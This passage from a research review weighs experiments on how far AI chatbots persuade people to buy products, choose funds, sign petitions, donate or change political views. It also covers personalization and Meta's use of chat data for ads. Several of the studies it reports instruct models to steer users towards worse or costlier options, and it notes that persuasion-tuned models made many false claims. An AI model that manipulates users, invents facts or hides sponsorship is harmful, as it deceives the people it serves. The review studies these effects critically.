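where $c$ is the fee on each contribution, $m$ is the final fee and $G$ is the growth of the index, which is the same for both funds. For someone who invests 100 units, Fund A gives $98 \times 0.91 = 89.2$ times $G$, and Fund B gives $94 \times 0.97 = 91.2$ times $G$. Fund B is therefore better however the index performs. For anyone investing 66 units or less, Fund A is always better. Economists call the worse option "dominated".

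The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had information on how much each person had invested, along with instructions to promote one randomly chosen fund. When asked neutrally in a separate check, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time. Other participants got advice from a person who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference in points |
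|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no bank mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot provided by a bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The chatbot could raise that share by more than 20 percentage points or lower it by almost 30, depending on its instructions.

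Competence only partly protected people from bad advice. Among those who had invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. People also rated the chatbot's bad advice nearly as highly as its good advice (3.75 against 4.08 out of 5 when no bank was mentioned).

### Disclosing the bank's interest

In the bank version, investors learned that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more sceptical, but it had no measurable effect on the chatbot's influence. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% when nobody mentioned a bank.

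This disclosure was vague, however, because investors didn't learn how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it. Someone who knows only that a bank has an interest in the outcome can't tell which way to correct for it, and may reasonably assume that the bank profits from good advice. The labels in the bookshop experiment were a stronger test of disclosure because they identified the sponsored products, but they also had little clear effect.

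### Chatbots against human advisers

The bank's chatbot influenced people more than ordinary human advisers did, whichever fund it was promoting. The share of investors who chose the promoted fund was 9.9 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with a human adviser when both promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points higher when both promoted the worse one.

The professional advisers came closer to the chatbot. Their group included only 200 investors, and the differences from the chatbot were borderline significant in one direction and not significant in the other, so it is unclear whether the chatbot outperforms a professional. In the online shop that Fang and colleagues studied, the chatbot and the human agents also sold about equally well.

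In the transcripts, investors most often sent only one message, and few sent more than three, which casts some doubt on the idea that chatbots persuade through long exchanges. The chatbot's influence must have come largely from one or two well-written replies. A fixed sales message might have worked as well, although the chatbot could fit its reply to the investor's question. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it saw a fixed message.

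Greubel and colleagues tried to explain the chatbot's advantage over human advisers. Neither the types of argument nor measures of writing style, such as how analytical the language was, accounted for it. They then had a language model rate each transcript for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, and controlling for this difference reduced the gap in success rates from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2.

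The rating model was GPT-5 mini, which had also written the chatbot's advice and might rate its own style higher. A check with Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results. Even fair ratings would show only that the chatbot succeeded because its advice was persuasive, not what made it persuasive. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person, and some may have trusted the chatbot's arithmetic more.

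### Spending more when nobody has paid

Ordinary assistants may also change what people spend, even with no advertiser involved. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with purchases on Amazon. They gave each of 265 participants €15 to buy an item of clothing and let them keep what they didn't spend. One group used ordinary search, while the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products.

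All three chatbot groups spent more on average than the search group. The increase was largest with the customized version, at more than €1 per person. The products didn't have noticeably better Amazon ratings. People in the chatbot groups reported lower trust and found the task harder, so trust in the assistant can't easily explain the extra spending.

Zac and Gal offer two explanations. The chatbots tended to suggest established brands, which often cost more, whereas Amazon's search favours best-sellers. The customized version also used slightly warmer language. In one conversation, it suggested that a slightly more expensive black T-shirt might save the buyer money in the long run.

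The bookshop and clothing experiments held different things constant, which may explain why the results for ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini seem to conflict with the small effect of the chat format in the bookshop. In the bookshop, the search page and the chatbot drew on the same catalogue, and the random choice of sponsored books made brand and price irrelevant to the result. In the clothing experiment, the assistants could change which products people saw. An assistant can therefore favour well-known brands without any sales pitch, and a smaller brand such as Corvane might have to pay just to appear beside them.

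Each group had only about 66 people, so small differences in spending may be due to chance. Amazon ratings are also a crude measure of a T-shirt's quality, because they don't show whether it suits the buyer.

### Spoken and typed conversations

*Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) also tested the chat format, but held the wording constant. It asked 218 students to imagine buying an iPad and to choose between 14-day delivery for $2.75 and two-day delivery for $11.75. Some heard the offer from a voice assistant, some typed to a chatbot that used the same script, and some read it on a web page.

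| How people got the offer | Chose the faster delivery |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 51.9% |
| Text chatbot | 23.8% |
| Web page | 23.2% |

Typing to a chatbot made almost no difference compared with reading a web page. This fits the small effect of the format in the bookshop experiment. However, this comparison had about 73 people in each group, so it could have missed a difference of about 10 points.

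The voice assistant more than doubled the share who paid for faster delivery. Park and colleagues argue that spoken information is harder to keep in mind, and that this is most true of prices because comparing them takes effort. In another of their experiments, people who heard an offer for chocolates correctly answered an average of 1.35 questions about the prices, compared with 2.47 for people who read it. The two groups did equally well on questions about the chocolates themselves.

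Most of these purchases were imaginary, but the effect also appeared when students spent real money on coffee. In that experiment, 74.1% of those using the voice assistant added a snack, compared with 60.0% of those using a web page, though this result was borderline. The researchers also found that 15,585 households spent about 10% more on rented films and programmes in the six months after they began using a voice assistant. There was no control group, so the assistant may not have caused the increase.

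None of the offers was sponsored, and the voice assistants followed simple scripts. Speaking to a person who read out the same script didn't have the same effect, which suggests that the voice assistants' stiffness contributed to it. Newer assistants that converse more naturally may make prices easier to follow. If they don't, sponsored products read aloud could sell better because people lose track of the price, even if the assistant describes the products neutrally.

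### How far the results apply outside the experiments

Investors in the fund experiment had very little money at stake. The index grew by an average of 18% per period, so six equal contributions grew to a total of about 11.1 times one contribution. For someone who invested 100 units each period, choosing the worse fund cost an average of $2 \times 11.1$, or about 22 units, which is less than 6 pence. Across all the amounts people could invest, the average loss was at most about 9 pence. Investors therefore had little reason to check the chatbot's sums, while the human adviser stood to earn £2.50.

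People might be more careful with their pensions, but they might also rely more on advice when a decision is complicated and frightening. The experiments can't show which tendency is stronger. Greubel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that real investors buy dominated funds.

Participants in the bookshop also had to choose a book, so the chatbot only had to influence which one they chose, whereas an ad usually has to persuade someone who may buy nothing. The researchers asked participants not to look the titles up online, but someone shopping at home can read reviews, ask a friend or put the decision off.

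This makes it misleading to compare the bookshop results with those for display ads. Active promotion raised sponsored choices from the 20% expected by chance to 61.2%, an increase of 206%, whereas a typical display campaign produces an increase of 5% to 8%. If only a tenth of the chatbot's effect carried over to a real shop, the increase would still be about 21%. But no experiment has established that a tenth is the right fraction, and the figure applies only to a chatbot that actively promotes products.

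Each experiment also covered a narrow range of products. E-books are cheap and hard to judge before reading, which makes a recommendation unusually useful. A chatbot may have less influence over someone rebuying their usual brand of detergent. Someone who buys a laptop or a jacket can find out that the advice was bad and return the product.

Paying people to participate could bias the results in either direction. People on Prolific are paid to finish a task, so they may read a chatbot's replies more attentively than they otherwise would, or accept its first suggestion to save time. The bookshop participants had also agreed to join studies that might deceive them, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers.

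The chatbot in the bookshop experiment was probably less persuasive than a commercial one could be, because it had to promote books picked at random, whereas a real advertiser would try to reach people who already like that kind of book. Salvi and colleagues also point out that a single session can't show what happens over months of use. People might come to trust the assistant more, or learn to recognize its sales pitch.

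The bookshop also had no competition between sellers, since the chatbot promoted only one book in five. If all five publishers paid for equally good promotion, each would again get about 20% of the choices, and the company running the chatbot would keep their payments.

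## Whether political persuasion results carry over to purchases

Because few experiments have measured what people buy after talking to a chatbot, much of the case that chat ads are powerful relies on larger studies of political belief. Those studies show that a model told to persuade can change people's stated opinions, and can get some of them to sign a petition or give away a little money. They don't show how much a model could sell, because the prompts that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most people to act, and nobody had to spend money they had before the study.

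In all of these studies, the researchers told the model to persuade, so the results apply at most to a model that actively promotes a product, not to an ad card shown under an answer.

### How far political opinions moved

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the most advanced models in the last round of experiments moved by about 9 to 12 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

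Unlike the bookshop experiment, this study had a group that only read a fixed 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. The conversation moved opinions by roughly 10 points and the fixed message by roughly 7. Dialogue therefore seems to add something, but about two-thirds of the effect came from text that a company could print on a web page. Even the extra third is in some doubt, because *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A 200-word message that people are paid to read is also much closer to a native ad than to a banner.

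People are harder to persuade about a presidential election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100 in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and add that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

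The most often repeated comparison is slightly more favourable to the chatbot. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. This is the closest the political research comes to a ratio between the effects of a conversation and an ad. But the conversation took about six minutes and a television ad takes perhaps 30 seconds, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

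Vargiu and Nai say about a third of the effect lasted a month. That estimate depends on how closely people's later changes tracked their first ones. When Lin and colleagues compared the two groups directly a month later, the difference in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size, and too small to distinguish from zero in the smaller sample that returned.

### AI against champion debaters

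Kobi Hackenburg's group at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned bonuses for doing well. The people they were trying to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

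| Persuader | Average words per message | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 59 | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 294 | about 13 |

The persuasive effect was 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online and 6.9 points for professional canvassers. None of the human persuaders did better than the AI by a statistically significant margin.

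The third row of the table matters most for advertising. When the AI had to write short messages and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore came from writing more and faster, and there is little sign here that it was especially good at reading people. A chatbot that keeps its replies short on a phone might lose much of that advantage.

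Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Overlapping teams ran all of these studies except the one by Argyle and colleagues, so the agreement among the results is a bit weaker as evidence than it would be if the teams were unconnected.

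### Did attitudes and actions move together?

A company that sells jackets cares whether people buy them, and only indirectly what people think of them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions. They had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Afterwards people could sign on the petition's own website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished signing.

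Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, conversations raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions on average.

But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

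These correlations are weak evidence because there were only eight strategies, and they differed little in how many signatures they got. With so few strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for one strategy, telling the model to supply facts about the issue, are more convincing. It was among the best ways to change opinions in both experiments, but in the second it got the fewest signatures of all eight, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by 23.7 points.

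The two effects also occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it but hadn't yet acted.

This makes it hard to predict sales from the opinion studies. A chatbot that gains three more points of agreement than a fixed message might not gain any more signatures, let alone customers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that comparisons between conversation and static messages may not hold for behaviour.

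### Donations as the nearest bridge

A donation costs money, so it is the closest thing to a purchase in this research. In the last experiment of the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each participant talked to Claude or a canvasser, or had a neutral chat, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

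The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, which is why the AI was said to be more than three times as effective. That ratio compares the increases, not the total gifts. If people gave 30 pence after a neutral chat, for example, they would give about 51 pence with the AI and 37 pence with the canvassers, so the AI's total would be 1.4 times as large. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain.

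The AI's lead over a human came from getting 6 percentage points more people to give something and from getting about 13 pence more from those who gave. A shop that sells a jacket at a fixed $115 gains only from the first effect, since a barely convinced customer pays the same as a very convinced one. For most purchases, then, 6 points is a better guide to the AI's advantage than "three times".

There are other reasons to be careful about treating these donations as sales:

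- The money was a windfall of at most £1, handed out by the study. AppcoUK's real donors had given an average of about £36 each.
- A donor doesn't have to wonder whether the product will fit, or whether another shop has it for less.
- The canvassers had to type, with copying and pasting switched off. People who raise money for a living may do better in person.
- Nobody saw a banner or read a written appeal, so the experiment can't show whether a conversation raises more than an ad does.

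The effect of AI on donations also depends heavily on what the model asks for. In the petition study, the models asked people to sign, and donations were a side effect. The average gift rose by only 8 pence, or 4.9% of the bonus, and by 12 pence even when people had £2 or £4 to give.

One less-noticed result in the petition study is closer to shopping than the headline donation figure. People had some money set aside for charity and could leave it with the petition's sponsor or send it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They were like the cyclist who has already decided to buy a jacket and only has to choose the brand. The conversation made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the sponsor in the first experiment, and 6.1 points more likely to choose it in the second. These effects are useful for a seller, but far smaller than the 34 points that active promotion added in the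 bookshop.

The donation effect did not last either. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people donated.

### Why the results may overstate effects on sales

The same shift in opinion can produce many new buyers or almost none, depending on how close people already were to buying. Suppose people's interest in the Corvane jacket, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and a conversation raises everyone's interest by 13 points. If the average starts at 50 and people buy once their interest passes 60, the share who buy rises from 31% to 56%. If the average starts at 30 and people buy only above 90, the share rises from 0.1% to 0.9%.

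More people are probably close to changing their minds about a policy than are close to buying most products, because agreeing with a policy costs nothing. In the debater study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. A chatbot seems very unlikely to get half the people who don't want a $115 jacket to buy one.

Participants in the debater study were also paid about £12 an hour and typically talked for 14 minutes. Few people would give an advertiser that much time unpaid. If 1% of the people shown a Sponsored Agent opened it, and the conversation raised their purchase rate by one percentage point, the ad would produce one extra buyer per 10,000 people shown it, about half of what a typical Facebook display campaign achieved.

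Vargiu and Nai raise the related problem that people encounter many competing political messages in real life and can turn to or ignore any of them. Shoppers encounter at least as many competing messages.

Sellers may also be unable to use the most persuasive methods from the political research. The 2025 study estimated that a chatbot tuned for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. A political campaign might accept that error rate, but a company whose chatbot invents a waterproof rating can expect returns, angry reviews and possibly action by a regulator.

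### Why they may understate them

People tend to care more about their party than about brands, and weaker preferences should be easier to change. The political studies offer some evidence for this. Lin and colleagues found an effect of 2 to 3 points on the choice between Harris and Trump, on which most Americans had made up their minds long before. In their similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points. Few people have a lifelong loyalty on that issue, and most product choices are probably more like it than like a presidential election.

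The cyclist also came to the assistant wanting to buy something. Attention, which the political researchers consider one of the main obstacles, is mostly not a problem if the promotion is part of an answer she asked for. If the petition study is a guide, AI is good at getting people to act on what they already want.

That comparison is limited because many of the people who signed would have done nothing if the chatbot hadn't asked them, whereas the cyclist would probably have bought a jacket anyway. The chatbot can therefore change which jacket she buys more easily than whether she buys one.

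It matters less if an ad's effect fades when the goal is a sale rather than a vote, because a shopper only has to stay persuaded until she pays, while a voter has to wait for polling day. This helps mainly with cheap things that people buy on the spot. People may think about a car or a mattress for weeks, which gives the effect time to fade.

Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gives as a reason for doubt about effects in real politics. This knowledge may have weakened the effects, so the true effects could be larger. In the British transparency experiment described earlier, opinions moved about half as far when people knew the chatbot's intent and instructions. An assistant that promoted products without saying so would avoid this reduction, though it might break the law.

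The company running an assistant could also train it on the outcomes of its conversations. In the 2025 study, the researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9. The researchers had about 56,000 conversations to learn from. A company with a billion weekly users and records of their purchases would have far more data, and could train the assistant directly on sales.

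These arguments apply to different kinds of purchase, so they don't simply cancel out. The political figures are probably too low for shoppers choosing between similar products, which is consistent with the 34-point effect in the bookshop. They are probably too high for persuading people to spend money they would otherwise have kept. The bookshop results are consistent with this too, since active promotion there mostly took sales from other books.

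### Facts in politics, faint praise in the bookshop

So far, chatbots seem to persuade shoppers and voters in different ways, which makes it harder to trust the political results as a guide to sales.

In politics, the number of factual claims strongly predicts persuasion. The AI in the debater study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, and about 12 when held to human speed and length. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions. People were about equally persuaded by true and false claims, and were poor at telling which persuaders were making things up. The evidence that the claims themselves cause the persuasion is still indirect, because limiting the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims together.

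In the bookshop study, the best predictors of success were warnings about the unsponsored books and flat descriptions of them. Salvi and colleagues also found that the models' language became slightly less analytical and much more confident when they described sponsored books. They note that this differs from earlier research, where most of the persuasive effect came from evidence and analysis.

Part of the difference comes from the task. A chatbot arguing for a policy makes the case for one position, while a chatbot selling books describes five and can choose which ones to make sound dull. There are also few facts that would settle which novel to read. Laptops and waterproof jackets have specifications, so a chatbot selling them might rely more on factual claims, as political chatbots do.

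The teams also measured different things. Salvi and colleagues didn't count checkable claims, and the political researchers had no rival product descriptions to examine. The two patterns may have something in common that neither team was looking for. The bookshop models wrote more about sponsored books, so in both settings the models said more for the favoured side. Criticism of a rival product can also be a factual claim, such as a warning that another jacket feels clammy.

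In the petition study, facts changed opinions but won no more signatures than other techniques, which is a reason to doubt that they would be the best way to sell. They may still help get people to act. The factual prompt raised signing by 16 points, and the chatbot that beat the canvassers at raising donations was told to give concrete facts about what a gift achieves. Most techniques seem to work about equally well when the aim is action.

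### An experiment that would test transfer

The best test would take place in a real online shop, where customers spend their own money and can leave without buying. The shop would randomly divide people who ask its assistant about rain jackets into five groups:

1. An ordinary answer with no promotion.
2. The same answer with a Corvane banner beside it.
3. The same answer followed by a fixed sales message for Corvane.
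4. A chatbot that promotes Corvane with as many facts as it can.
5. A chatbot that promotes Corvane by playing down the other jackets.

Comparing the second group with the last two would provide the missing comparison between a banner and active promotion. The third group would show how much of the effect depends on dialogue. If the fourth group bought more Corvane jackets than the fifth, the political finding about facts would also apply to these purchases. The shop should count all jacket sales as well as Corvane's, to separate new purchases from switching between brands, and should track returns. It could also ask people to rate the brand, to see whether opinions and sales moved together. It should ask only a random half of each group, because the question itself might influence sales.

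If 10% of people would buy the Corvane jacket without promotion, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,800 people in each group. To distinguish between two kinds of promotion with purchase rates of 12% and 13%, the shop would need about 17,000 people in each group, or 85,000 in all. That is slightly more than took part in the 2025 study of political opinions.

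## Whether knowing the user makes an ad more persuasive

Researchers apply the term "personalization" to three ways of using what a company knows about someone to sell to them. The evidence is strongest for the simplest, choosing a product the person is likely to want. Researchers have more often studied matching an ad's wording to someone's personality, but the results are weaker.

In the cyclist's case, the three would look like this:

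- **Choosing the product.** The ad system shows her a rain jacket because she asked about rain jackets, and shows a man with insomnia a mattress. Sales rise because more of the people who see each ad want what it offers, even if the ad is no more convincing.
- **Fitting the wording.** She would see the Corvane jacket either way, but the system guesses that she is adventurous and writes "Chase the storm" instead of "Arrive dry". This sells more only if different kinds of people respond to different messages.
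- **Adapting turn by turn.** A model promoting Corvane reads that $115 is too much for her and answers that objection, then the next one. This helps if people's reasons for not buying vary too much for a fixed message to cover them.

A banner or an ad card can use the first two. Only a model that replies can use the third.

### Personality ads on Facebook

The best-known evidence for tailoring an ad's wording to the user comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), in which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues described Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used the pages people had liked to estimate how outgoing or open to new experiences they were, and wrote different ads for different personalities. Ads that matched a person's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched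 or unpersonalized ones.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns weren't properly randomized. Facebook's system learns who responds to an ad and shows it to more people like them, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different people within it. If "Chase the storm" reached the people who were already shopping for outdoor clothes, it would outsell "Arrive dry" even if the wording made no difference.

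Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's system was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but their data can't show whether they are, and the Facebook trials that Gordon later analysed show that comparisons without random assignment can be very inaccurate.

### The debate experiment and its correction

A randomized experiment with GPT-4 seemed to give much better evidence. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each debate GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

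The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no such facts. The outcome is the odds that people agreed more with their opponent's side after the debate.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

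The well-known result in the first row means that when GPT-4 with personal facts and a human weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. But that figure combines the effect of the facts with any advantage GPT-4 had without them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, for instance, cites a similar figure as evidence of the power of personalization.

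The right comparison is between the first two rows, where the odds were about 49% higher with the facts (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49). The original article called this difference significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment can't establish that the facts helped. With only 150 debates of each kind, it can't rule out a large benefit either.

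The team also instructed GPT-4 to use the facts "astutely", so even a significant result couldn't have shown whether the facts or the instruction caused it. GPT-4's writing was much the same with and without the facts, at least on the features the team measured, such as length and analytical tone.

### Why tailored wording adds so little

Larger political studies have found small benefits from personalization. In their 2025 study of British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization increased persuasion much less than better training and prompts did. In political experiments by Argyle and colleagues, personalized messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written generic one.

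A likely reason is that people differ less in what persuades them than the idea assumes. Suppose half of Corvane's audience is outgoing and half is reserved:

| Message | Outgoing people who buy | Reserved people who buy |
|---|---|---|
| "Chase the storm" | 12% | 10% |
| "Arrive dry" | 10% | 11% |

If everyone sees "Chase the storm", 11% buy, compared with 11.5% if everyone sees the message that suits their personality. Knowing every customer's personality perfectly adds only half a percentage point because the better generic message already works on nearly everyone it could. If the system guesses right only three times in four, 11.125% buy, so three-quarters of the gain is lost.

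Wrong guesses about the user can also make an appeal less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations on people who had money to give. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In both studies, appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person raised less than either the generic or the correctly personalized ones.

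The closest evidence on ads that sell products comes from two studies in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). Both compared ads made by AI with ads made by people for an imaginary phone.

| | Personality ads | General ads |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 400 | 800 |
| What the AI made | One line of text from GPT-3.5 | Text from newer models and an AI-generated picture |
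| Basis of the appeal | Openness or neuroticism (a tendency to worry) | Authority, popularity, scarcity or reasoning |
| Preferred the AI's ad | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| Preferred the human's ad | 48.9% | 40.9% |

The last two rows compare AI with human advertisers, and no participant chose between a personalized ad and a general one, so the results don't show that general persuasion beats personalization. The general ads were also made with better models and included pictures, and participants often mentioned colours and overall look when explaining their choice.

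The first study did test matching in another way. People who scored high on openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the AI's openness ad, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. After seeing the neuroticism ad, people who scored high on neuroticism gave a lower rating than everyone else, 3.77 compared with 4.15, though this difference could be due to chance.

Even the positive result is hard to interpret, because it compares different people who saw the same ad. People who like new things may like new phones whichever ad they see. When participants saw all four messages side by side, 58% chose one of the two written for openness, so those may have been better ads. A cleaner test would randomly show people with the same personality either a matching or a generic message.

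*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment* also summarizes experiments in which AI-written political ads that matched people's personalities were slightly more persuasive than ads that didn't. So tailored wording may well have a real effect, but it looks too small to explain why a chatbot would sell more than a banner ad.

### Adapting to the person's replies

The evidence for adapting turn by turn is somewhat better, though researchers have rarely isolated its effect. In the large political study, conversations were more persuasive than fixed messages, but they were also longer, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. In the bookshop experiment, people chose sponsored books more often when those books were linked to their stated tastes, though the link may not have caused the choices.

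One small experiment tested a chatbot that adapted to things people hadn't said. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the four, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size after every turn, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. The participants didn't know about the data during the first two conversations.

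With the data and instructions, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations, compared with 12 of 46 without the data.

The body signals may not be what made the chatbot more persuasive, because the version without them also lacked the instructions to adapt. In a pilot, judges noticed emotional adaptation in nearly every reply when the model had both the data and the instructions, and in 15% when it had only the instructions. The data therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, but the pilot didn't measure persuasion. The sensing chatbot also asked questions less often (68% of its replies contained a question mark, against 92% for the other version), so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive.

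### What a chat reveals that browsing doesn't

A cyclist's search for "women's waterproof jacket" shows what product she wants. In her chat, she also says that she rides to work, overheats, has been disappointed before and won't pay more than $120. An advertiser could use those details to choose a product or answer an objection without knowing anything about her personality.

People often share this kind of detail. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. A quarter of those concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, and 12% mood, personality or state of mind. Only 1.5% gave the person's age, so most of what people revealed came up while they were asking for help.

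The researchers then removed messages in which people described their own demographics, and asked Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to guess those traits from the rest. They could compare ChatGPT histories with searches for 212 Indian users. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how often the model's guesses were right with how much of each group it identified.

| Trait | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches |
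|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Chats did better on three traits and searches on the other three, including income, the trait many advertisers would want most. With 212 people, some of these gaps could be due to chance. The comparison gives little reason to think that chats reveal much more than searches about who someone is. Chats probably have a larger advantage in revealing what people need and why, which the comparison didn't measure.

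Many of the guesses also rested on stereotypes. Among all 1,057 users, the model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and it misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group. Overall, it got gender right about three-quarters of the time. At that level of accuracy, tailored wording lost most of its gain in the Corvane example. A company with better models and its own account data would probably make fewer mistakes.

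Personality is harder to check because user accounts don't list it. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were better than human readers at inferring attributes from dialogues, including the five personality traits psychologists most often use. But the dialogues were synthetic, and real conversations may contain fainter clues.

### How Meta uses AI chats

Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose ads since 16 December 2025. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. These ads can appear as ordinary banners or posts on Facebook or Instagram, so the targeting draws on a conversation but the ad itself is not conversational. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook's revised policy covers people's prompts, the assistant's responses and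 the actions people request.

Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show ads. In Zaman and Garimella's ChatGPT data, the categories closest to that list made up only about 12% of the messages with personal information. The list leaves out work, habits, money and mood, and mood matters most for the mental-health chatbots discussed later.

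Meta's users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out of having their chats with its chatbot used, according to the company's privacy policy manager, cited in reporter.gr's *Η Meta θα χρησιμοποιεί τις συνομιλίες των χρηστών με το chatbot της*. Génération-NT's *Meta utilise vos conversations IA pour vous cibler avec de la publicité* reports that the practice doesn't extend to the EU, the UK or South Korea. In the US, more than 36 consumer groups have complained to the FTC, according to The News International's *Meta AI ads policy raises privacy concerns across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* (2026).

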